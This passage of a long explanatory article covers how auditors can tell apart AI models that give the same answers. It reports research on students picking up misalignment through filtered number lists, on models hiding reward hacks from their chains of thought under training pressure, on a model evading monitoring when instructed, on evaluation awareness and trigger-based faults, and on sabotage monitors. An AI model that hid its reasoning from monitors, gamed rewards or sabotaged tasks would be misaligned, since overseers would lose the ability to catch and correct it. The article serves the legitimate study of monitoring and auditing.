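| Llama and Minitron | 0.8% | 2.2% |

DistilBERT, like DistilGPT2, lacked the head for repeated items. Ablating the head that detects numbers reduced BERT's performance by 6.6% and DistilBERT's by 100%. Ablating one late MLP hurt BERT more, reducing its performance by 77%, compared with 5% for DistilBERT. The Llama pair had the smallest gap, and its student was slightly more confident than its teacher.

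These comparisons don't separate the effect of distillation from the effect of size. Haskins and Adams attribute the students' fragility to having fewer weights, which leaves less room for backup components. A small model trained without a teacher might be just as fragile. The ablation results are firmer evidence than the circuit diagrams, because extraction methods can return one of many interchangeable circuits.

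### Copying the method as well

A developer who wants the student to use the teacher's method can add that aim to the loss. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, pair attention heads in the two models and train the student with

total loss = task loss + λ × Σ (1 − CKA),

where the sum runs over the pairs and λ sets the importance of the second term. CKA, or centred kernel alignment, measures whether two heads treat the same inputs as similar to one another. It is 1 if they do so in exactly the same pattern and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. It ignores rotations and changes of scale, which needn't affect what a network computes. To pair the heads, Wadhwa and colleagues ablated each one and matched those with similar effects on accuracy.

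In one task, a model read which objects were in which boxes and then had to name the contents of a box. The teacher, a Llama model with 8 billion weights, was 85% accurate. A student with 3 billion weights started at 72% and reached 78% with ordinary distillation and 82% with circuit distillation. With randomly paired heads, accuracy fell to 63%, so the benefit depended on the matching, not just on the extra term. In a second task, about what characters in a story believe, the student went from 58% to 63% with ordinary distillation and 65% with circuit distillation, still well below the teacher's 76%.

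The method needs white-box access to the teacher, a known circuit for the skill and a student that already has a weak version of it. For a broad ability such as predicting ordinary text, the relevant circuit may include most of the model. Similar activations in paired heads are evidence that both models follow the same steps, but they don't fully demonstrate it.

### Two students with the same outputs

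DistilGPT2 differed from its teacher in size and, to some extent, in its answers. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) removed both differences. They studied unlearning, which is training a model to lose a skill or piece of knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. They asked whether a model has really lost a skill once its outputs match those of a model that never had it.

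They ran the experiment once with languages and once with arithmetic:

| | Language version | Arithmetic version |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted skill | Korean | multiplication and division |
| Wanted skill | English | addition and subtraction |
| Size of every model | about 100 million weights | about 300 million weights |
| Training data of the skilled model | 1 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Korean | all four kinds of problem, mixed with English text |
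| Training data of the teacher | 1 billion tokens of English | addition and subtraction problems, mixed with English text |

The experiment had three stages:

1. Lee and colleagues trained a skilled model on all the data and a teacher on data without the unwanted skill.
2. They trained two students to match the teacher's probabilities, using the KL divergence as the loss. One student started from random weights and the other started as a copy of the skilled model. The data for this stage included Korean text or multiplication and division problems, so the students also learned to match the teacher's poor predictions on the unwanted skill.
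3. They trained both students and the teacher on the unwanted skill for 500 steps and measured their progress every five steps. This took about 8 million tokens of Korean in the language version, and about 2 million tokens of multiplication, division and English text in the arithmetic version.

In the second stage, the loss approached zero for both students, so their outputs nearly matched the teacher's and each other's. In the third, the student that had started as a skilled model learned the unwanted skill much faster than the other. This happened with Korean and arithmetic, and at all ten learning rates tested (the learning rate controls how much each training step changes the weights). The student that had started from random weights learned at about the same speed as the teacher, which had never encountered the skill.

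Two very small networks show how this is possible. Both compute *u* × *v* × *x* from an input *x*. The first has weights *u* = 0 and *v* = 5, and the second has *u* = 0 and *v* = 0.1. Both output 0 for every input, so no prompt can distinguish them. Now train each for one step to output 1 when *x* = 1, using the squared error (1 − *uv*)² and a learning rate of 0.01. The step adds 0.01 × 2 × *v* to *u* and leaves *v* unchanged. The first network then outputs 0.5 and the second 0.0002. The first improves more because its *v* was already large, although *v* had no effect on the output while *u* was 0. The formerly skilled student may have kept useful structure for Korean in a similar way, although the experiment doesn't show where in the weights it was.

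Whether this matters depends on what people can do with the model. If a company keeps the weights private and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model (train it further), both students give users nearly the same answers. If it publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning, anyone can carry out the third stage. An auditor can use prompts to test the claim that a model can't answer questions in Korean, because that claim is about outputs. The claim that the model can't easily relearn Korean is about its weights, so the auditor has to fine-tune a copy to test it, and should compare the result with a model that never had the skill.

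The two students' outputs matched only on average over the distillation data, so a small difference could have remained. The models were also very small by current standards, and half of the skilled model's language data was Korean. Data on a dangerous speciality would make up a far smaller share of a commercial model's training data, and might leave less behind after unlearning.

Developers who want to remove a skill don't usually have a teacher that never learned it. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed the skill with an existing unlearning method, then distilled the suppressed model into a student that started with random weights. One unlearning method cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%. The students relearned the skills considerably more slowly than the suppressed models did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without the unwanted data.

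Training a student from random weights is expensive, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

A larger α means more damage, more computation to repair it and slower relearning. At its strongest setting, the method made a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained from scratch on filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. It also slowed relearning in Gemma-2-2B, a public Google model, on questions related to weapons of mass destruction, but lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by 4.88%.

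### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A fresh network trained by distillation did not inherit an unwanted skill from its teacher. In other experiments, students acquired unwanted traits through data that seemed unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

In their best-known experiment, Cloud and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. They instructed the teacher to love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that wasn't a correctly formatted list, which left only digits, spaces and basic punctuation, and fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of the remaining replies. When asked for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, the student answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Students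 trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no comparable change.

More worrying traits passed to students in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which is known to make a model misbehave on unrelated topics too. They had this teacher generate lists of numbers, then removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the lists gave misaligned answers to neutral prompts like "hey I feel bored" almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. A student trained on the teacher's worked solutions to school mathematics problems gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, some of them recommending murder, even though a filter had removed wrong answers and any sign of misalignment from the training data.

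Unlike the speed of relearning Korean, these traits show up in a model's answers if the auditor asks about something other than numbers. Reading the training data is less useful, because neither people nor language models could reliably find references to the traits in the filtered data. Putting the number lists into a model's prompt, instead of training on them, had no effect on its favourite animal.

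### How numbers can carry a preference

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains part of the effect. It assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights and that the teacher then takes one small training step, for example towards answering "owl". If the student then takes a small step to imitate the teacher, its weights can't move against the direction of the teacher's step, whatever data it trains on.

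For a student that minimises squared error, the argument is short. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights. For some unrelated input, let *J* be the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in each output per unit change in each weight. The teacher's outputs on that input then shift by about *J*Δ. The student's step towards those outputs changes its weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ, and the inner product of the two changes is

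Δ · (*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0.

The result is zero only if the teacher's step had no first-order effect on its outputs for that input. Otherwise, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction and gets slightly better at whatever the teacher was learning. If the student starts from different weights, its derivatives differ from the teacher's, so the result is no longer a square and the argument no longer applies.

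The theorem covers one small training step and gives the direction of the change but not its size. It also doesn't strictly apply to the owl teacher, which was instructed to prefer owls, although Cloud and colleagues found similar results with fine-tuned teachers. Their comparisons of different models fit the theorem's condition that teacher and student start from the same weights. Among the GPT models they tested, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, and these two reportedly share an initialisation.

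In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for the preference inside two open models. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The team computed one for the teacher by averaging the difference between its activations with and without an instruction such as "You love cats". The average change that training made to the student's activations pointed in a similar direction to this vector.

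Several interventions suggested that the vectors caused the effect. Adding the student's vector to an untrained model made it express the preference. Undoing the change along that vector in a trained student removed over half the preference. When Blank and colleagues removed the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing numbers, students trained on those numbers picked up almost none of its preference.

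Their explanation is that a vector for "cat" also slightly changes which numbers a model chooses, in ways specific to that model and unrelated to cats. A student built on the same model can imitate those choices by acquiring the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. This also helps explain why some traits don't transfer. In one model, steering vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't change the favourite animal, and subliminal learning failed for the same four animals.

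The signal in any one number list is weak. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, scored each list by how much more probable it was with the biased instruction than with neutral ones. The score correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with the effect of one training step on that list. But when they trained students on groups of lists with similar scores, a group's average score correlated at 0.77 to 0.85 with the change after 200 steps. An auditor who inspects individual examples could therefore find little wrong with any of them.

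Liu and colleagues also tested a defence that penalises the student during training if it moves too far in the direction of the trait. In one setting it reduced misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. To use this defence, the developer has to know which trait to watch for. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues report in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that cruder methods which don't require knowing the trait, such as rewording the prompts or mixing data from several teachers, mostly suppress the effect.

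### Which models are affected?

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment on public models. They confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, found a smaller one in Gemma3-4B and found almost none in Ministral 8B. Even in Qwen it was uneven. Students trained on numbers from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than control students did.

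The effect extended to people. When the teacher's instruction favoured Donald Trump, about 78% of the Qwen student's replies named him as favourite politician, compared with 0.06% of a control student's. Chess moves also passed on preferences, though generally less well than numbers. For one animal, a simple classifier that van der Weijden and colleagues trained to tell the biased teacher's number lists from ordinary ones did barely better than chance.

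Cloud and colleagues had concluded that subliminal learning relies on teacher and student sharing an initialisation or a closely matched base model. In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, reported transfer between models that shared neither their starting weights nor the order of their training data. They also found it between models of different sizes and architectures. For hard-label distillation in Pythia, a family of small public models, they counted the students that named the target animal with a higher probability than any control student:

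| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 percentage points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 percentage points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 percentage points |

Chance can't explain even the last row, where Tang and colleagues counted 5,010 such students. Random variation would produce more than 586 only 5% of the time. But the typical effect was tiny, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after the student had trained long enough to damage its general language ability.

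The new result is consistent with the theorem, which shows that shared starting weights are enough to guarantee some movement towards the teacher, but not that they are required. It does contradict the broader reading of the earlier negative experiments, that subliminal learning requires shared weights. Cloud and colleagues averaged five runs for each pairing of GPT models, so they could easily have missed an effect of one percentage point. The hard-label evidence indicates that shared weights make subliminal learning much stronger but aren't necessary for it.

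Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, found something similar in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. A student trained only to match some of the teacher's spare outputs on random noise could then recognise digits, though it had never seen one. This still worked when teacher and student had different starting weights in their hidden layers, or even different architectures, as long as their output layers were compatible. When Brockers and colleagues randomised the student's digit outputs, its accuracy stayed at chance.

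In soft-label distillation, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, with no consistent advantage for students of the same model. This may be partly because a teacher that favours bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability even where it never appears in the text, and the student trains on those probabilities. Transfer fell sharply when Tang and colleagues left 43 tokens, all spellings of ten animals' names, out of the loss. Almost none remained from a Pythia model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million. Filtering the text doesn't remove this signal, because it is in the probabilities.

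Researchers still disagree about which other conditions subliminal learning requires. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) links the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added matrices instead of all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw the effect only with LoRA, and concluded that it requires an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. But Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia without either, by training all the weights with the simplest standard optimiser.

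A teacher model's answers don't fully predict what its students will inherit. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents that expressed it in different ways. First-person documents produced a stronger preference in the teacher than third-person documents did, but students picked up less of it. An auditor judging what a student may have inherited would therefore need to know how its teacher was trained as well as how the teacher answers.

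## What do written reasoning and activations add to the answer?

The bookkeeper who asked for the March total saw only "$41,830" from system B. B's chain of thought might have contained a line such as "I'll also make the due dates consistent", which would have explained the altered invoice. Its activations held much more information that B never put into words. An auditor who can see the chain of thought and activations can distinguish systems that give the same answer, but this evidence doesn't always show what led to the answer.

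### Text and activations

A model reads each token of its chain of thought back as part of its input, whereas its activations never appear in the text.

Writing out reasoning often helps the model compute the answer. In a standard transformer, each token passes through the layers once. Every new token starts at the first layer, so a result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes a token that carries it. A calculation with many dependent steps can need more layers than the model has. Writing down intermediate results gives the model another pass through the layers for each step.

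Each token carries very little of what the network computed. Choosing one token from 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits, since 2¹⁷ is about 131,000. If one layer's activations for that token are 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, they take up 65,536 bits. Many of those bits may be redundant, but the text can't record most of them.

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs more than others, often scores only the final answer, so a chain of thought that leaves out a cause of the answer gets the same reward as one that mentions it.

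Activations are exactly what the network computed, but they come without labels, so a statement such as "these neurons represent the date" is a hypothesis. Researchers still disagree about what small networks compute when they do modular addition.

### Does the text mention what caused the answer?

A common way to test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful is to add something to the prompt that influences its answer, then check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Suppose a model answers B to each of 100 questions. Researchers add a note to each question saying that a professor prefers C, and the model switches to C on 40 of them. Its chain of thought mentions the note in 10 of those 40 cases, or 25%. But answers vary between runs, so the model might have switched to C on 4 questions without the note. The note would then have caused about 36 switches, and the chain of thought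 would have mentioned it in at most 10 of them, or 28%.

Whether a chain of thought shows a hint's influence seems to depend on how much work the hint requires. Dhoot repeated an earlier study with eleven models and found that the models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, and wrote out the calculation when a hint required one. A model can act on "the answer is option 3" without writing anything, but it may need text to act on "the answer is option 391 × 47 − 18,374". On this evidence, a chain of thought is more likely to omit a simple influence, such as a user's stated preference, than a long calculation.

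Training can also make written reasoning less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an analysis of reward hacking from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score through a shortcut that the task's designers didn't intend. Google examined a small training run, separate from its production models, that put pressure on the chain of thought as well as the answer. The share of hacks that the chain of thought failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

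Over the same run, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%. If the first figure reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without access to the reasoning, which suggests that the pressure on the text caused the change. The reasoning still mentioned almost two thirds of the hacks at the end.

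Milder pressure on chains of thought may do less damage. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It checked whether this had reduced monitorability, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI found no clear reduction but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still aims to avoid grading chains of thought.

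### How much can a model do without writing?

If a chain of thought (CoT) is most reliable when the model needs it, an auditor has to know which tasks the model can do without it. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) describes a way to measure this. The study, known as Think Fast, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and tool use.

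The method has three steps:

1. Instructions and restrictions on the output format stop the model from writing any reasoning before its answer.
2. The researchers estimate how long a person would need for each question with a calculator, pencil and paper. They had recorded times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they relied on estimates from Claude Opus 4.7.
3. They fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The time at which the curve passes 50% is the model's no-CoT time horizon.

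One can write the curve as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ˢ),

where *p*(*t*) is the success rate on tasks that take a person time *t*, *h* is the horizon, and *s* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

For GPT-5.5, the horizon *h* was about three minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The horizon had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019. An earlier study found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks that allow a chain of thought. According to Ward and colleagues, the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most later gains came from written reasoning.

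The horizon measures what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, which may differ from what it usually does, since some models write out reasoning they don't need. It is an imperfect measure of reasoning because a model can answer some of the questions from memory. On the other hand, forcing an immediate answer is unusual for a reasoning model and may lower its score.

### The uncertain horizon of GPT-6 Astra

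In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* applied the method to OpenAI's newer model, with 37 of the benchmarks and about 29,000 questions. Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, so many of the questions were too easy to show where its limit lay. The estimate then depended heavily on how the researchers handled the missing hard questions:

| Short-answer benchmarks included | Estimated horizon |
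|---|---|
| All 31 | 2.5 hours |
| Only those where Astra's success varied between questions | 9 minutes |
| All 31, plus ten imaginary ones with tasks of 2 to 96 hours | 19 minutes |
| All 31, plus three imaginary ones with tasks of 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes |

The last two rows assume that Astra would fail every imaginary task. A reader objected that this assumption didn't come from the data. The researchers replied that the curve wasn't informative without it, and that Astra already did poorly on some much shorter puzzles. They put the horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

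Success also falls slowly as tasks get longer. In the 19-minute estimate, *s* is about 0.55, so the curve gives 80% success on 90-second tasks and 34% on one-hour tasks. An auditor therefore can't assume that Astra needs text for every task longer than its horizon.

The benchmark scores are firmer evidence of progress than the two horizons, whose confidence intervals overlap. Without a chain of thought, Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average score across all 37 was 19.5 percentage points higher. Its accuracy was 77% on competition mathematics, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5, but only 31% on sudoku, compared with 25%. The comparison is imperfect because Astra received a different instruction, which helped elicit immediate answers.

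AISI also found a large increase when it tested mathematics alone. According to 凤凰网科技, Astra could solve, without written working, problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. For every model AISI had tested before, the limit was about six minutes or less. These times aren't directly comparable with those in Think Fast, which uses average human times, because strong students work faster than most people.

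Ward and colleagues had extrapolated their trend to about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Even the low end of Astra's estimated range is above the 2028 figure.

### What increases reasoning without text?

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studies two properties that may make written reasoning less useful to a monitor. One is a model's ability to solve problems without a chain of thought. The other is controllability, its ability to follow instructions about what the chain of thought contains.

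OpenAI found that the first ability improves as a model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before any specialised training:

perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4. If it gives each one a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved reasoning without text. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models, as in hard-label distillation, can increase controllability.

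OpenAI calls both properties imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that scaling will make models harder to monitor through their chains of thought. The perplexity result is a problem for developers because better prediction of text is a basic aim of training a language model. draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the correlation in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and wants all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

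Developers have more choice about architecture. Redwood Research proposes that they report the "opaque serial depth" of their most capable models, including internal prototypes as well as released models. This depth is roughly the longest chain of dependent computations a model can carry out without writing anything readable in between. Outsiders would verify the figures, and Redwood suggests that employee interviews and whistleblower protection could let them do so without seeing the designs.

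### Models that repeat their layers

A looped language model increases this depth by sending each token through the same block of layers several times before producing the next token. A model that uses a ten-layer block six times gets sixty layers of successive computation while storing the weights of only ten. Astra reportedly uses this design, which Forkast calls recurrent depth.

In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (October 2026), Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues examined eight public looped models with up to 3.5 billion weights. Every iteration ends at the same point in the network, so the researchers could pass the state after each iteration to the output layer and see which token the model would have chosen if it had stopped there.

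In six of the eight models, the first iteration settled the top choice for 76% to 89% of the tokens in the answer. In a model called Huginn, the first iteration settled only a third of the tokens, and settling 90% took 8 to 11 of the 16 iterations. Problem difficulty had little effect on how often the top choice changed. The number of changes per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest of five levels of mathematics problems.

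More iterations didn't always help. Ouro-1.4B's developers trained it with four iterations. When Olszowiec and colleagues ran it with six, the extra two lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token of a prompt from 60.5% to 58.0%.

These results give little sign of long hidden deliberation in small looped models, but the later iterations still change the output probabilities. In the six models that decided early, 73% to 88% of that change came after the top choice was final. If the first iteration settles 76% to 89% of the tokens, 11 to 24 tokens in a 100-token answer change later, and any one of them could change the rest of the answer. The study looked at which token was leading, which reveals little about what else the states contain. Its models are also far smaller than Astra.

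### How a linear probe works

Researchers often use a linear probe to find out what else activations contain. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A real probe may use thousands of activations, but two are enough to show the principle.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a network distinguishes test prompts from real ones. Two test prompts produce the activations (3, 1) and (2, 0), and two real prompts produce (1, 2) and (0, 1). Training the probe means finding weights that separate the two groups. Here the weights 1 and −1 work:

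score = first activation − second activation.

Both test prompts score 2 and both real ones score −1, so the probe can label any positive score "test". A new prompt with activations (2, 1) scores 1, so the probe classifies it as a test.

The probe's success shows that the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. For example, one network might output the sum of the two activations and another only the first. The probe works equally well in both. To see which network uses the information, researchers can move the activations across the probe's threshold and leave everything else unchanged. Changing (3, 1) to (1, 3) changes the probe's score from 2 to −2. The first network's output stays at 4, so it doesn't depend on what the probe measures. The second network's output falls from 3 to 1.

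In a large network, such interventions need controls. The new activations might be unlike any that real prompts produce, so the output could change because the network is in an abnormal state. Researchers can check this by making an equally large change in a random direction, or by pasting in activations from a real prompt, as in the interchange interventions described earlier. If an intervention doesn't change the output, a second copy of the information elsewhere in the network may have compensated.

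A probe can also fail when the activations contain the information it is meant to detect. Suppose two activations are (0, 1) or (1, 0) on test prompts, and (0, 0) or (1, 1) on real prompts. No linear probe can classify all four pairs correctly, because no straight line separates the two groups. The network could still use the information by computing whether the two activations differ.

### Probes for signs of a test

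Both problems matter in practice when auditors probe for evaluation awareness. If test prompts are tidier than real ones, a probe may learn to detect tidiness. High accuracy then wouldn't show that the model registers being in a test, let alone that this affects its behaviour. Auditors can check the first by running the probe on untidy test prompts and tidy real ones, but they need an intervention to check the second.

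Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, tried to make it harder for models to use information about whether a prompt came from testing or real use. He trained them so that probes could no longer easily read this information from chosen activations. The experiments covered two public models and three deliberately constructed faults: agreeing with certain users' scientific mistakes, writing insecure code after a trigger, and revealing memorised private data.

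The training could suppress all three faults without a measurable loss on the intended tasks. For agreeing with mistakes, training at a moderate strength sharply reduced both the misbehaviour and the probe's accuracy. The insecure code fault disappeared in some cases even though the probe could still detect signs of a test, so an auditor who relied on the probe alone would have concluded that nothing had changed. In some runs, stronger training made a suppressed fault return.

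Santos-Grueiro takes a failed probe to show only that probes of the kind he used couldn't extract the information from the activations he examined. The information may still be there, so a claim that signs of a test don't influence a model also needs evidence about the model's behaviour.

### How much is a clean chain of thought worth?

Written reasoning can still add a great deal to what a monitor learns from actions. In the September tests, Astra also monitored 263 records of agents' work for sabotage. At a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, it caught 54% of the sabotage when it saw only the agents' actions, and 99% when it also saw their chains of thought. GPT-5.5 did about as well, with 56% and 99%. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025),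 by researchers from several leading laboratories, recommends using it alongside other safety methods, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may not stay effective.

More evidence now supports the warning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to Forkast, controllability rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra. OpenAI had earlier described low controllability as good news because it suggested that models couldn't easily disguise their reasoning.

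OpenAI's concern about Astra is based largely on tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI concludes that Astra could do so when instructed, but it hasn't found hidden messages in the model's ordinary-looking reasoning. It thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that recent models had trouble keeping specified content out of their reasoning when that reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.

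The rates from Google's training run give a sense of what an auditor loses. Suppose a model hacks its reward in 10% of runs, and its chain of thought never mentions hacking in the other 90%. When the text omits 11.2% of hacks, a clean chain of thought lowers the probability of a hack from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.112) / (0.1 × 0.112 + 0.9) ≈ 1.2%.

When the chain of thought omits 36.4% of hacks, the same calculation gives a 3.9% chance that a run with a clean chain of thought contains a hack. A clean chain of thought is still informative, but the remaining risk is about three times as high as in the previous case. A chain of thought that openly describes a hack is strong evidence of one in both cases.

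Developers may be able to restore some lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. The reward doesn't come from a monitor, so it doesn't directly teach the model to satisfy one. The paper tests this training on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for example because earlier training had compressed it, and monitorability improved in all three. In models that hadn't lost monitorability, the training also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe answers.

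## How much can cost and timing differ behind the same answer?

The length of a model's chain of thought affects the price and response time, even when the provider hides the text. System A used 3,000 tokens to find the March total, and system B used 120,000. Commercial models with similar results often differ widely in cost, and many of these differences have ordinary explanations.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall benchmark score of GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Lower prices alone could explain the saving. Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of Astra's prices. For cached input, which is text the service has processed before, Sol costs a tenth as much as Astra. If both models used the same number of tokens of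 each kind, Sol would cost between 10% and 20% as much as Astra.

GPT-6.2 Sol's predecessor had the same prices and scored one point less than Astra. It cost $0.72 per task, compared with $3.26 for Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). That is 22% of Astra's cost, slightly more than the difference in token prices alone would give, so the predecessor probably used more tokens than Astra.

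Models with equal scores can still answer many questions differently. In September, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61 on the same index, which combines many tests. But Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives their hallucination rates as 51% and 92%. This rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question. On 100 questions that neither model knew the answer to, Astra would guess on about 51 and GPT-5.6 Sol on about 92, so their replies would differ on at least about 41.

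### Who can measure what?

An auditor can measure the cost of a request in several ways, but no single party can usually see all of them:

| Quantity | Who can measure it |
|---|---|
| Tokens | The provider can count all of them. The customer can count only the visible ones. |
| Time | The customer, the provider and anyone who can watch the connection |
| Memory | Whoever runs the server |
| Energy | Whoever runs the server or the data centre |
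| Money | The customer sees the bill. The provider also knows what the request cost to run. |
| Calls to other services | The owner of the computer the agent runs on, and the services it calls |

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) compares what different observers can learn about agents on company computers. The owner of a computer can log which program started, which connections it opened and which addresses it looked up. Someone who watches only the encrypted network traffic has to infer what the agent is doing and can't tell which program or user is responsible.

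Energy use depends strongly on output length, but a large network also does more arithmetic per token than a small one. Token counts are therefore a better guide to computation when an auditor compares two runs of one model than when comparing two different models.

### The same answer with 25 times the reasoning

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, compared the bills of eight models on nine benchmarks. One question came from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and concerned the odds of winning a lottery. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both gave the right answer, 116, and their visible solutions followed much the same steps. The difference was in the hidden reasoning:

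| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | 461 tokens | 11,749 tokens |
| Visible solution | 562 tokens | 586 tokens |
| Price per million output tokens | $14 | $3 |
| Cost of the output | 1.4 cents | 3.7 cents |

Gemini's bill was higher even though its price was lower. Chen and colleagues found such reversals in 21.8% of their comparisons between models. In an updated version of the study, the share was about one in three of 336 comparisons, according to *The Price of Thinking* (2026). When Chen and colleagues excluded hidden reasoning from the bills, 70% of the reversals disappeared.

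Other studies have found large differences in average token use between models of similar accuracy. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 200 questions in mathematics, programming and science, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used the CogniLoad reasoning benchmark.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OckBench | GPT-5.4 (medium effort) | 82.0% | 3,177 |
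| OckBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (maximum effort) | 82.5% | 83,585 |
| OckBench | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 7,481 |
| OckBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.5% | 28,582 |
| CogniLoad | o4-mini | 76% | 6,232 |
| CogniLoad | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 14,416 |

The 26-fold gap between GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek overstates what a typical user would see, because Du and colleagues chose the questions on which models' token use varied most. Differences in how models divide text into tokens changed the counts by at most 10%, so they can't explain the gap. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* reports smaller gaps between groups of models, with public-weight models using 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions.

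DeepSeek was still cheaper on OckBench. Its output for all 200 questions cost $4.70, compared with $9.50 for GPT-5.4, because each of its tokens cost about a fiftieth as much.

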